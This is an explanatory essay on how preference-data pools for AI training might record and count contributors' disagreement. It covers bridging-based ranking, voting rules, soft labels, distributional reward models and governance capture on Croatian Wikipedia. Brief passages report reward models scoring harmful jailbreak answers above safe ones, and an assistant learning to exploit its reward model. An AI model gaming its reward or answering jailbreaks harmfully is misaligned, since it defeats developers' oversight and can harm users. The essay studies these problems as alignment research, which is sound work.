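Community Notes is the fact-checking program of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write notes on posts that may mislead people, and others rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. *Birdwatch*, a 2022 paper named after the program's original title, introduced the formula for working this out from the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give it as

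predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of all ratings
- i_u, how generous rater u is
- i_n, how helpful note n seems once the other terms have done their work
- f_u and f_n, the positions of the rater and the note on a line that the program infers from who agrees with whom

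The product f_u · f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it accounts for the support a note gets from people expected to like it. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of i_n more heavily than large values of f. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and i_n rises only when people on both sides like the note. Under the thresholds in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still used those thresholds this November, though X's full system now adds more models and checks.

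Few notes reach helpful status. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) puts the share at 8.5% (267,538 of 3,133,544 notes) in the data that X released on 1 October 2026. About a fifth of all notes state that a post is *not* misleading, and X's rules prevent these from being displayed. Leaving them out raises the share to 10.6%. Andreou and Sirivianos found a similar figure, 10.85%, among the 2.3 million notes with enough ratings to analyse. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reported that the share had been broadly falling since May 2024.

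The rate also depends on the subject. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, 27.2% of notes about scams qualified, compared with 6.7% of those on immigration and 6.3% of those on Israel and Gaza. A pool that copied the rule would probably produce the fewest labels on the subjects that most divide its contributors.

To apply the formula to the drug item, assume that earlier labels put the 20 contributors in two camps of ten, equally far from the midpoint. Everyone in one camp chose B, along with one person from the other. Count a choice of B as 1 and a choice of A as 0, set μ at 0.5 and treat all the contributors as equally generous. The effects of viewpoint then cancel out, and the score for B is

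i_B = (11 − 20 × 0.5) / (20 + 0.15) = 0.05

The 0.15 is the penalty on large scores. B falls far short of the 0.40 threshold and A scores −0.05, so neither gets a label. Even with 18 votes out of 20, B would score 0.397, just under the threshold.

When the camps are the same size, then, the rule behaves like a very strict supermajority. The two rules differ when one camp is larger. Suppose all 16 contributors in the camp that favors helping chose B, and all four in the other camp chose A. B would have 80% of the vote and easily pass a two-thirds rule, but its cross-group score would be close to zero because nobody in the other camp supported it.

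Requiring agreement between camps protects a minority whose views are underrepresented because of how the pool was recruited, but it also lets a very small camp block a label. Such agreement shows that people who usually disagree can both accept a response, but it doesn't make the label correct. It is most useful for finding compromises like C. For that purpose, a pool should ask contributors whether each response is acceptable instead of making them choose one.

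The program also has to learn the camps from people who have judged many of the same items, and pools with one person per item, such as PRISM, don't have such people. Even with enough data, a model that places people on a single line may miss the disagreement that matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Community Notes raters divide both on left–right politics and on something the researchers interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided them least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, contributors who agree about politics could easily disagree about drugs, and a model that placed them on one political line would put them in the same camp.

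Scoring people by their agreement with the outcome is also risky here. In September 2022, Community Notes began to base contributors' right to write notes on how well their ratings matched the final results. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the center. The new policy may not explain the whole change, because X also revised its rating form on 3 October 2022, as Wack and Warren note. *Auditing the Auditors* separates before from after at a date only two days earlier. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest judging contributors by how consistent their ratings are once their viewpoint is taken into account, so that people who consistently dissent keep their influence.

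The same 20 people can thus produce B, C or no label at all:

| Rule | Assumption added to the 11–9 vote | Primary label | Best use in a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | None | B | Decisions the contributors have authority to make |
| Two-thirds majority | None | None | Labels that users will treat as settled |
| Dawid and Skene | The same camps opposed each other on 40 earlier items | B, almost certain | Factual questions with some careless contributors |
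| Ranked pairs | Contributors also rank C | C | Choosing among several responses |
| Cross-group agreement | Two equal camps | None | Finding responses that opponents both accept |

The last column is a judgment, since nobody has compared these rules on the same preference pool. The people running a pool should announce their counting rule before anyone votes and publish the individual labels, so that anyone who prefers another rule can recount them.

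### A record of the disagreement

*Wikibench* already stores the data needed for a recount. The record below adds the history of the dispute. Its entries for the drug item are invented, including the vote in which a random panel of 101 later put adults' safety first.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the drug item |
|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | Each person's choice, made before seeing anyone else's | 11 for B, 9 for A |
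| Confidence | Whether each person felt sure | 17 sure, 3 unsure (2 chose B and 1 chose A) |
| Reasons | A tag and a short explanation for each label | For B: safety rule (7), agrees with an earlier comment (2), A sounds preachy (2). For A: rule against helping people break the law (5), taking drugs is wrong (2), B understates a danger (2, contradicted by a toxicology reference) |
| Outcome | The procedure, the date and the closing statement | Discussion closed without consensus. Panel later ruled for B, 58–43 |
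| Primary label | The adopted label, or "none" | B |
| Rule cited | The rule behind the primary label, and its version | Drug-safety rule, version 1 |
| Dissent | The best case against the outcome, written by someone who believes it | "The advice makes an illegal act easier, and being an adult doesn't make it legal." |
| Version | What changed and when, with earlier versions kept | 1: original prompt. 2: user's age added, 20 labels, no primary label. 3: panel ruling |

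Recording how confident labelers are lets users of the dataset see how fragile a result is. One of *Wikibench*'s sorting tools gives an unsure label half the weight of a sure one. If two of the 11 labels and one of the 9 in an 11–9 split were unsure, the result would become 10–8.5. Dropping the unsure labels would make it 9–8. Some of the tool's users also wanted to mark the primary label as uncertain, because they weren't always convinced even after a discussion.

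Community Notes has a way of recording reasons that takes contributors only a few seconds. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset built from the program, contains eight standard reasons for calling a note helpful, such as clarity, and ten for calling it unhelpful, such as missing key points. These tags are easy to count but can't set out an argument, so a contested item also needs a sentence of explanation.

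A closer could then classify each reason by the kind of problem it reveals. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews, distinguishes error, ambiguity, subjectivity and identity. An identity problem means that the annotator isn't from the intended group. On the drug item, 12 people cited opposing rules. The closer would file their reasons under ambiguity, which would show the pool how many contributors a clearer rule might help.

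The dissent has its own field because a later panel can't learn the losing side's best argument from the number nine. A developer who wants a more cautious assistant could also use the dissent to decide whether to depart from the primary label.

Old versions of labels need to stay available. Andreou and Sirivianos could not finish one of their comparisons on the ratings they started with, because X's public release keeps only the newest snapshot. OpenAssistant kept messages that moderators deleted but left them out of its training files. A pool could do the same with superseded labels, except that researchers could still download them.

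### What the record costs

*Wikibench*'s validation study gives a rough idea of the labour involved. The researchers offered five editors $90 each for about three hours of labelling and discussing 33 changes, which comes to 27 minutes of combined work and almost $14 per change. At that rate, the roughly 600 safety disputes in MultiPref would take about 270 hours and cost $8,200, with only five people per item and no closer. Good software could lower the figure, since the editors used ordinary Wikipedia pages, which the researchers say are slower than their tool. But a dispute about drugs might take longer to settle than one about a damaged article.

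Most items don't need all eight fields. A pool could collect a label, a confidence tick and a reason tag for every item, and ask for explanations and dissents only when contributors disagree.

Privacy is harder to protect. A reason such as "this advice helped me when I was using" is valuable evidence, but it is also an admission that could get someone fired. Replacing names with codes helps only a little, because many labels under one code reveal a lot about the person who gave them. Andreou and Sirivianos placed 1.07 million raters on political and institutional scales using only public ratings. Anyone could do something similar with a large enough pool of preference labels.

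The pool could give each person a new code for every item. Nobody could follow a contributor's views from one dispute to the next, but researchers couldn't estimate each person's reliability or find groups that regularly disagree. A reasonable compromise is to publish labels under changing codes, remove personal details from the reasons, and give the version that links each person's labels only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. *Wikibench*'s participants might object, since they considered openness essential to trusting the data. But they were judging changes to articles, and few people would mind making their opinion of a routine edit public.

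The full record is also awkward to use because many training programs expect a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and a developer in a hurry will use whichever file fits that format. OpenAssistant released several variants of its data and recommended one for most purposes. A pool could likewise offer a simple table alongside the full record. For the drug item, the table should contain the prompt, both responses, the primary label and the 11–9 count, so that people who never open the full record can still see that the vote was close.

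## What models learn from majority labels and from recorded disagreement

A developer can train on the drug item's primary label, B, or on the 11–9 vote behind it. With only two responses, B scores higher either way, and the choice affects only the size of its lead. With three or more, the two kinds of training can rank different responses first.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Reward models turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The formula has no term for the voter. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, which can be the voter's identity or the instructions the voter was following.

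Training on pooled votes provably amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by the average share of people who prefer it to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose a new prompt has responses A, B and C, and 60% of the contributors rank them A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A.

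| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most people prefer A to B and A to C, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. No set of scores can match all three shares, and fitting the formula to them puts B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. The reward model would then predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

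Suppose the pool reduces each pair to its majority label before training. Every share becomes 100% or 0%, so the averages become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and A gets the highest score. The training data no longer record that 40% of contributors put A last.

Either result is defensible, since most people prefer A to each alternative and B is nobody's last choice. But in choosing which file to download, the developer may have picked a voting rule without realising it.

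The Borda count has its own weaknesses. B wins here only because C is on the ballot. Without C, A beats B 60–40. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, A would overtake B. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, which shows that no voting rule for combining people's rankings can always meet a few basic conditions of fairness.

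For the drug item, pooled training would pick the same winner as ranked pairs. If the 20 contributors also rank the compromise response as they did before, it averages 0.675, the harm-reduction advice 0.45 and the refusal 0.375. Many pools collect only one comparison per prompt, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. But reward models generalise, and refusals, compromises and full answers are compared across thousands of prompts, so something like the A, B, C example could arise between types of response, though this is an inference from the theorem.

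Pooled votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little reading but deprives a few of information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, and they warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. A pool that also stores reasons contains at least some evidence of what is at stake for each side.

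### Methods that keep the disagreement

The simplest method is to train on *soft labels*, which are the proportions of the vote. For the drug item, the training loss is

−(0.55 log P + 0.45 log(1 − P))

where P is the predicted chance that someone prefers B. The loss is lowest at P = 0.55, a lead of 0.20 points. Training on the 20 votes one by one has the same target, although *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes how the two ways of delivering it can lead models to different solutions. A pool can also ask each contributor for a probability instead of a single choice, an option that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses.

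A soft label reduces the preferred answer's lead over the other, but the reason for a small lead can't be recovered from its size. A reward model could score two nearly identical recipes 0.20 points apart, and do the same for two answers about drugs that people bitterly dispute. Several methods from 2022 to 2024 tried to preserve more of the disagreement.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained one shared model with a separate output for each annotator. For the drug item, such a model would predict all 20 votes. The original version then averages the outputs to get one answer, which loses much of the information in the separate outputs.

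Gordon and colleagues (2022) replaced that average with a jury. In jury learning, the developer chooses the mix of people whose judgments should count, and the model predicts how they would vote. In the drug item, a jury of twelve would choose the refusal if eight members came from the cautious camp, and the advice if eight came from the other camp. The developer's choice is visible, but someone still has to justify it. The method also needs information about annotators that many datasets don't have.

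Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) studied offensive text, where the people a statement targets may be a small minority of annotators. Their model predicts which group the text targets and how members of that group would rate it. This makes sense for an insult, but the drug item affects people who use drugs, their families and anyone they might endanger, so contributors would first have to agree on who counts as the affected group.

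*Distributional preference learning*, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where a and b are two responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. The researchers tested both on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which some contributors had judged helpfulness and others harm. They hid that difference from the models and measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) above a safe one.

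| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harm labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

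The cautious versions judge a response by the bottom 1% of its range. Without this rule, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, so most of the benefit came from the rule. The models still detected the mixed instructions. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harm data, but only 53% on the two combined.

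A cautious scoring rule can also decide a dispute over values. Suppose the harm-reduction advice has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while the refusal has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that 67% of people prefer the advice. At the 1st percentile, though, the advice scores −1.33 and the refusal −0.66, so the cautious rule favors the refusal. That may be the right policy for instructions on making weapons, but the people running a pool shouldn't adopt it for drug advice without telling contributors.

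Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. For the drug item, each camp's first choice could get two points, its second choice one and its last choice none. If both camps rank the compromise second, it wins because it is the only response that gets at least one point from each camp. The method depends on how the developer defines the groups and on whether points are comparable across them. Like a rule that requires cross-group agreement, it can also give a tiny group a veto.

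Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that preferences alone don't determine the scale of the scores in the mean-and-variance approach. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, the model predicts a 55% preference for B if B's mean is 0.13 higher and the combined standard deviation is 1, or if those figures are 1.3 and 10. To set the scale, they add two coarse labels to each response, one for whether it passes a lower standard of quality and one for a higher standard.

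If a pool set these standards at "acceptable" (0 points) and "good" (1 point), it could estimate the spread from its contributors' answers. Suppose 80% call the harm-reduction advice acceptable and 50% call it good. The advice then has a mean rating of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.19. If 60% call the refusal acceptable and 40% call it good, the refusal has a mean rating of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.97, so opinion about the refusal is more divided.

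Fang and colleagues' method improved accuracy, but its extra labels came from other AI models. One of those models alone scored 93.1% on one of the two test benchmarks, well above any trained reward model the paper reports, so part of the gain probably came from training on a more accurate model's labels.

### Five ways to handle the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a 2026 conference paper by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, tested several ways of handling disagreement when training assistants. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, some as hostile as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" They scored each response on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical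 bias.

This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with an average of 3.1 people rating each pair. Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but the researchers counted any difference as disagreement, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models.

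| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only those on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods can make models safer.

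The results for averaging weaken that conclusion, because averaging also reduces each response to one label, yet it did about as well as keeping every rating. One reason may be that an average can preserve a strong objection. If three people rate a response's toxicity at 5, 3 and 3, the majority rating is 3, but the average is 3.67, which rounds to 4.

This setup also put majority voting at a disadvantage. With about three raters choosing among five answers, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. This may explain why the majority rating did hardly better than one person's. Twenty people voting between two responses would tie far less often.

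The amount of data also differed. According to the extended version of the paper, every individual judgment became a training pair in the full dataset, while the consensus version had fewer examples. If only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings, the consensus version contained roughly 260 responses. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of training pairs.

Most importantly, every version trained the models towards lower toxicity. The models started without the usual safety training or with their refusals removed, so they had plenty of room to improve. A method could outperform the others by reducing toxicity further, a goal all sides accepted. On the drug item, a polite refusal and polite advice could both score close to zero for toxicity, and the contributors would still disagree over which was better.

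The choice of judge also matters. Conservative and Black participants rated the responses higher for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores on that quality to the models trained on conservative or Black feedback. The higher ratings may have given those models less to correct, or GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect the kind of empathy that liberal and White participants prefer. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, but we can't tell from that agreement whose idea of empathy the scores reflect.

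The team also found that models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for models trained on the same ratings simplified to agree or disagree. This is a modest reason for a pool to record how strongly people prefer a response.

### Predicting the votes instead of the winner

In the Learning With Disagreements shared task, teams compete to predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which asked teams to predict both the distribution of labels and the label each annotator chose. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

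The table compares the best result on individual labels with a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The figures are error rates for irony and logical inference, and the average distance from the true rating, as a share of the scale, for sarcasm and paraphrase.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
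| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Logical inference | 500 | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

On the irony data, only the winning team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task harder. That can't be the full explanation, because the sarcasm data had even more annotators and four teams clearly beat the baseline there.

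The two small datasets included the annotators' written explanations, and the three leading systems on those datasets used the explanations. This supports asking contributors for reasons, although the same four people also labelled every item, which must have made their labels easier to predict.

The leading systems predicted each person's labels first and derived the overall distribution from those predictions. Examples of a person's earlier labels were decisive for the top two systems, which used large language models. The team that won overall found that age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. Maintainers who want to model a pool's contributors may therefore learn more from stable codes that link each person's labels than from a survey about their background, though the codes also carry the greater privacy risk.

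None of the four datasets involved safety or a choice between AI answers, and the competition tested systems only on annotators whose earlier labels they had access to. It therefore did not test how well a system can predict a new annotator's view of drug advice.

### Newer tests on contested items

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports less favorable results for the standard methods. It compared majority labels, soft labels and separate annotator outputs on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that annotators had classified as hateful, offensive or neither. On posts where annotators disagreed, about 70% of all three models' predictions matched the majority label. Soft labels did not significantly improve results on any group of disputed posts, and the separate outputs did worst.

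But that last model averaged its outputs before it answered, so the test doesn't show that the individual outputs failed to reflect the minority's views. The study couldn't try jury learning because HateXplain has no demographic data.

Soft labels helped in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies enthymemes, or arguments with an unstated part. Annotators disagreed most about implicit enthymemes, and majority voting tended to mark these cases as containing no enthymeme. The model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of implicit enthymemes, while the one trained on soft labels found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the change in labels may not account for the full gain.

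*What Majority Labels Hide* found that soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested Arabic comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked too many comments as contested. They identified contested comments only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method, so a pool shouldn't rely on such a model to decide which items need discussion.

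The closest comparison for preference pools comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained the same reward models on soft labels and on majority labels from MultiPref, the dataset with roughly 600 safety disputes. They tested the models on RewardBench, where each pair has a designated better answer, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Zero is perfect, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

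| Model size | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Soft | 44.7% | 0.264 | 55.6% | 0.248 |
| 1 billion | Majority | 58.6% | 0.310 | 56.2% | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| 3 billion | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | Soft | 72.6% | 0.203 | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| 8 billion | Majority | 69.0% | 0.244 | 59.9% | 0.275 |

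Neither kind of label consistently produced more accurate models. On human preferences, the majority-label models had Brier scores above 0.25 at every size, which is worse than a constant guess of 50% would score. Models trained on soft labels scored slightly better than that guess. This advantage was less consistent on other data. With HelpSteer2, for example, majority labels gave the 8-billion-parameter model the better Brier score on PPE-P.

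The team also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models from MultiPref to train a small assistant. With the majority-label version, the assistant soon learned to exploit the reward model, and its answers got worse according to a stronger reward model. The soft-label version held up better. The two versions did about equally well when used only to pick the best of several answers. This suggests that overconfident scores are a bigger problem when an assistant is trained to maximize them, but the experiment used only one small assistant and relied on another AI model as the judge.

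Fang and colleagues also discarded every pair with a tied vote. Many MultiPref pairs have an even number of votes and can tie, so the comparison leaves out some of the most contested pairs.

### Accuracy, calibration and fairness

Two reward models can be equally accurate on a disputed item even when one is overconfident. Suppose one model gives B in the drug item a 55% chance of being preferred and another gives it 95%. Both match the majority label, since 11 of the 20 contributors preferred B, but their Brier scores against the individual votes are 0.25 and 0.41. Developers can't check for this overconfidence without the votes, so a pool should publish them for its test items as well as its training items.

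A well-calibrated model can still support an unfair decision. It would correctly predict a 55–45 split even if organised newcomers had produced that split or the closer had ignored half of the comments. Fairness depends on who could take part, whether the closer followed the announced rules and whether the losing side could appeal.

Researchers could still test what the training method contributes by training two assistants on the same contested items, one with majority labels and one with soft labels, using equal amounts of data. People from both camps could then judge which answers are acceptable without knowing which assistant wrote them. The most informative results would be the share of each assistant's answers that both camps accept and the rate at which each camp rejects them.

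### One answer to give

Keeping the split in a reward model doesn't keep it in the assistant. Reinforcement learning usually raises the expected score while applying a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, the best solution has

odds of B over A = e^((r(B) − r(A)) / β)

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. With the drug item's lead of 0.20 and β = 1, the assistant would give B and A in the ratio 11 to 9. Fang and colleagues set β at 0.02. At that value, the odds for B are about 23,000 to 1. Real training stops before it reaches this solution, but it pushes in the same direction, and a slight majority among contributors can become near-certainty in the product.

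A developer could raise β or choose between the two answers at random. About 45% of users who asked the drug question would then get a refusal by chance, and many would ask again.

An assistant can also adapt to each user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each person their own weights for combining them. Once the shared functions are fixed, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. This suits disagreements over length or tone, because giving one person short answers doesn't affect anyone else.

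Adapting the answer to each user can't settle the drug item, because the contributors disagree about whether users should get the advice they ask for. On such questions, the developer has to choose one answer for everyone, and can follow the panel's ruling, the majority or its own policy.

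## Who takes part, and how the process can be captured

A vote or a panel can only reflect the people who take part in it. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users would prefer B, the harm-reduction advice, and 40% would prefer A, the refusal. If 1% of B's supporters and 2% of A's join the pool, every 10,000 users supply 60 contributors who prefer B and 80 who prefer A. The pool then has a 57% majority for the refusal, although nobody has cheated and every vote counts equally.

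A random panel drawn from that pool is likely to have the same imbalance, and a larger panel makes a majority for A more likely. A panel of 11 would have a majority for A 69% of the time, and a panel of 101 would have one about 93% of the time.

### Few readers edit, and few editors vote

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that Croatian Wikipedia has readers on about 4 million devices and has averaged 181 active editors a month since 2016. That is about one active editor for every 22,000 devices. Surveys have found for years that most Wikipedia editors are men.

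Even fewer people help to choose administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block users. German-language Wikipedia elects them, and Schwitter (2024), in *Offline connections, online votes*, compiled 1,191 of these elections. Eligible editors used about 3% of their 6.8 million chances to vote. Of the 30,004 people eligible at least once, only 5,022 ever voted for or against a candidate. Half of those voted seven times or fewer, while the most frequent voter voted 807 times.

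Pools of preference annotators can be just as lopsided. OpenAssistant's annotators were mostly male, and at one stage a few crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's data. PRISM's organizers spread the work much more evenly, with about five conversations per participant. Organizers of a volunteer pool can't easily choose who joins, but they can limit how many items one person labels.

### Politically mixed teams

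The mix of contributors may affect the quality of the work as well as the result of a vote. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) examined about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 to +1 by how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism or American conservatism. Editors with few such edits scored close to 0.

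The polarization of an article's team is the variance of its editors' scores. Four editors at 0 give a variance of 0, while two at −1 and two at +1 give the maximum of 1. A machine-learning model then graded each article on a six-step scale, using only features of its text.

More polarized teams had better articles in all three subjects, after Shi and colleagues allowed for article length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors. One extra unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19 on political articles, and by about 2 on social issues and science. The figure for politics is so large because a whole unit is the difference between a uniform team and one split between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and by the same model an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%.

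The talk pages suggest why mixed teams might do better. These teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects, but in more varied language. They argued at greater length, made fewer toxic comments, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Surveyed editors said the worst conflicts pitted one person against a like-minded group, and these often ended in bans.

Editing articles about conservatism doesn't mean someone is conservative, though. Among 28 American respondents, the scores correlated only 0.35 with party identification. Editors also chose their own articles, so people willing to work with opponents may just be better editors.

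This is a reason for a pool to recruit enough people from each side of a dispute that neither side is isolated. Doing so doesn't guarantee better labels, because Wikipedia's editors also had shared policies to argue from. Shi and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so anyone who wants to influence that article has to work with opponents. In an open pool, however, a group that loses an argument could copy the dataset and start its own version.

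### Friends and votes

Mixed membership helps less if people vote with their friends. Schwitter matched sign-up lists from more than 4,400 local meetups of German-language Wikipedia editors with votes in administrator elections. A candidate normally needs at least 50 supporters and two-thirds of the votes to win, and each person's vote is public.

Editors who had met a candidate at a meetup in the previous year were more likely to vote, and more likely to vote in favor. Schwitter's totals imply that these editors voted for or against the candidate in roughly 38% of the cases where they could, compared with under 3% for everyone else. Much of that gap must come from differences in activity, because people who go to meetups are also more active on the site. But the association remained when Schwitter compared each voter's behavior across elections and controlled for online contact with the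 candidate.

Contact with other voters also helped predict how people voted. A voter who had met an extra 1% of a candidate's supporters was about four percentage points more likely to support the candidate, while meeting an extra 1% of opponents was associated with a similar drop.

Schwitter can't tell whether people followed their friends, felt obliged to them, or had learned something useful about the candidate. Only the last would improve an election. If a pool elects its conduct panel, a secret ballot would reduce the pressure to please friends, but outsiders would find it harder to check the votes for duplicate accounts. Pressure from friends may also continue after the election, since well-connected editors seem to get lighter penalties from ArbCom.

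### How a small group ran Croatian Wikipedia

A close-knit group can go further and take over the positions meant to settle disputes. From at least 2011 to 2020, a few administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Between 2017 and 2020, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatian fascists during the Second World War, described it as a "collection and labour camp" and gave deniers' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

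Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out why the Croatian one was captured. Their interviewees described the takeover like this:

1. The founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a new generation of administrators replaced them.
2. For a time, one of the new leaders was practically the only active person with the power to appoint administrators.
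3. Another leader helped friends into office. The group agreed on its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them to everyone else as settled.
4. Two of the friends gained access to the technical data that helps to detect duplicate accounts. One of them eventually fabricated such data to defend the leader.
5. The group used duplicate accounts to rig elections, and blocked its critics. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias.

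Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on blocking and no procedure for removing an administrator. The people who should have investigated abuse also belonged to the group, so an ordinary editor had nobody on the site to appeal to.

Serbian Wikipedia was about as old and just as attractive to nationalists. One of its founders recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and giving them the power to appoint others after two. Its community later adopted rules for removing administrators, and required voters to have some recent edits and an account at least three months old. One editor said the members were split about 50–50 between liberals and right-wingers. A registered local charity supported the edition and brought it outside attention.

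Kharazian and colleagues conclude that the risk of capture is greatest when a project is worth capturing, closes its leadership to newcomers early, and relies on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The explanation is convincing for these two editions, but it depends partly on people's memories of events up to 17 years earlier. Serbian Wikipedia also had more editors and a larger population of speakers, which could explain some of its resilience.

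Editors were complaining about problems on Croatian Wikipedia by about 2007, and the press by 2010, as Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia*. Yet editors from across Wikimedia's projects didn't ban the leader of the group responsible until November 2020. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published an assessment by an outside expert, who thought the group was made up of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

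The assessment recommended that the Croatian community keep rebuilding its governance, choose administrators jointly with the related language editions, and consider merging with them. It also blamed the wider Wikimedia movement, which had failed to fix the problem through discussion and had no adequate alternative. Joint selection would suit small preference pools. Two pools could each elect some members of the other's conduct panel, so a group that took over one pool would still face outsiders on its panel.

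### Bans on the Chinese and Serbian editions

In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation itself intervened in the Chinese edition. It banned seven mainland Chinese users and took administrator access and other privileges from 12 more, according to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site. It also warned 12 users about canvassing in elections.

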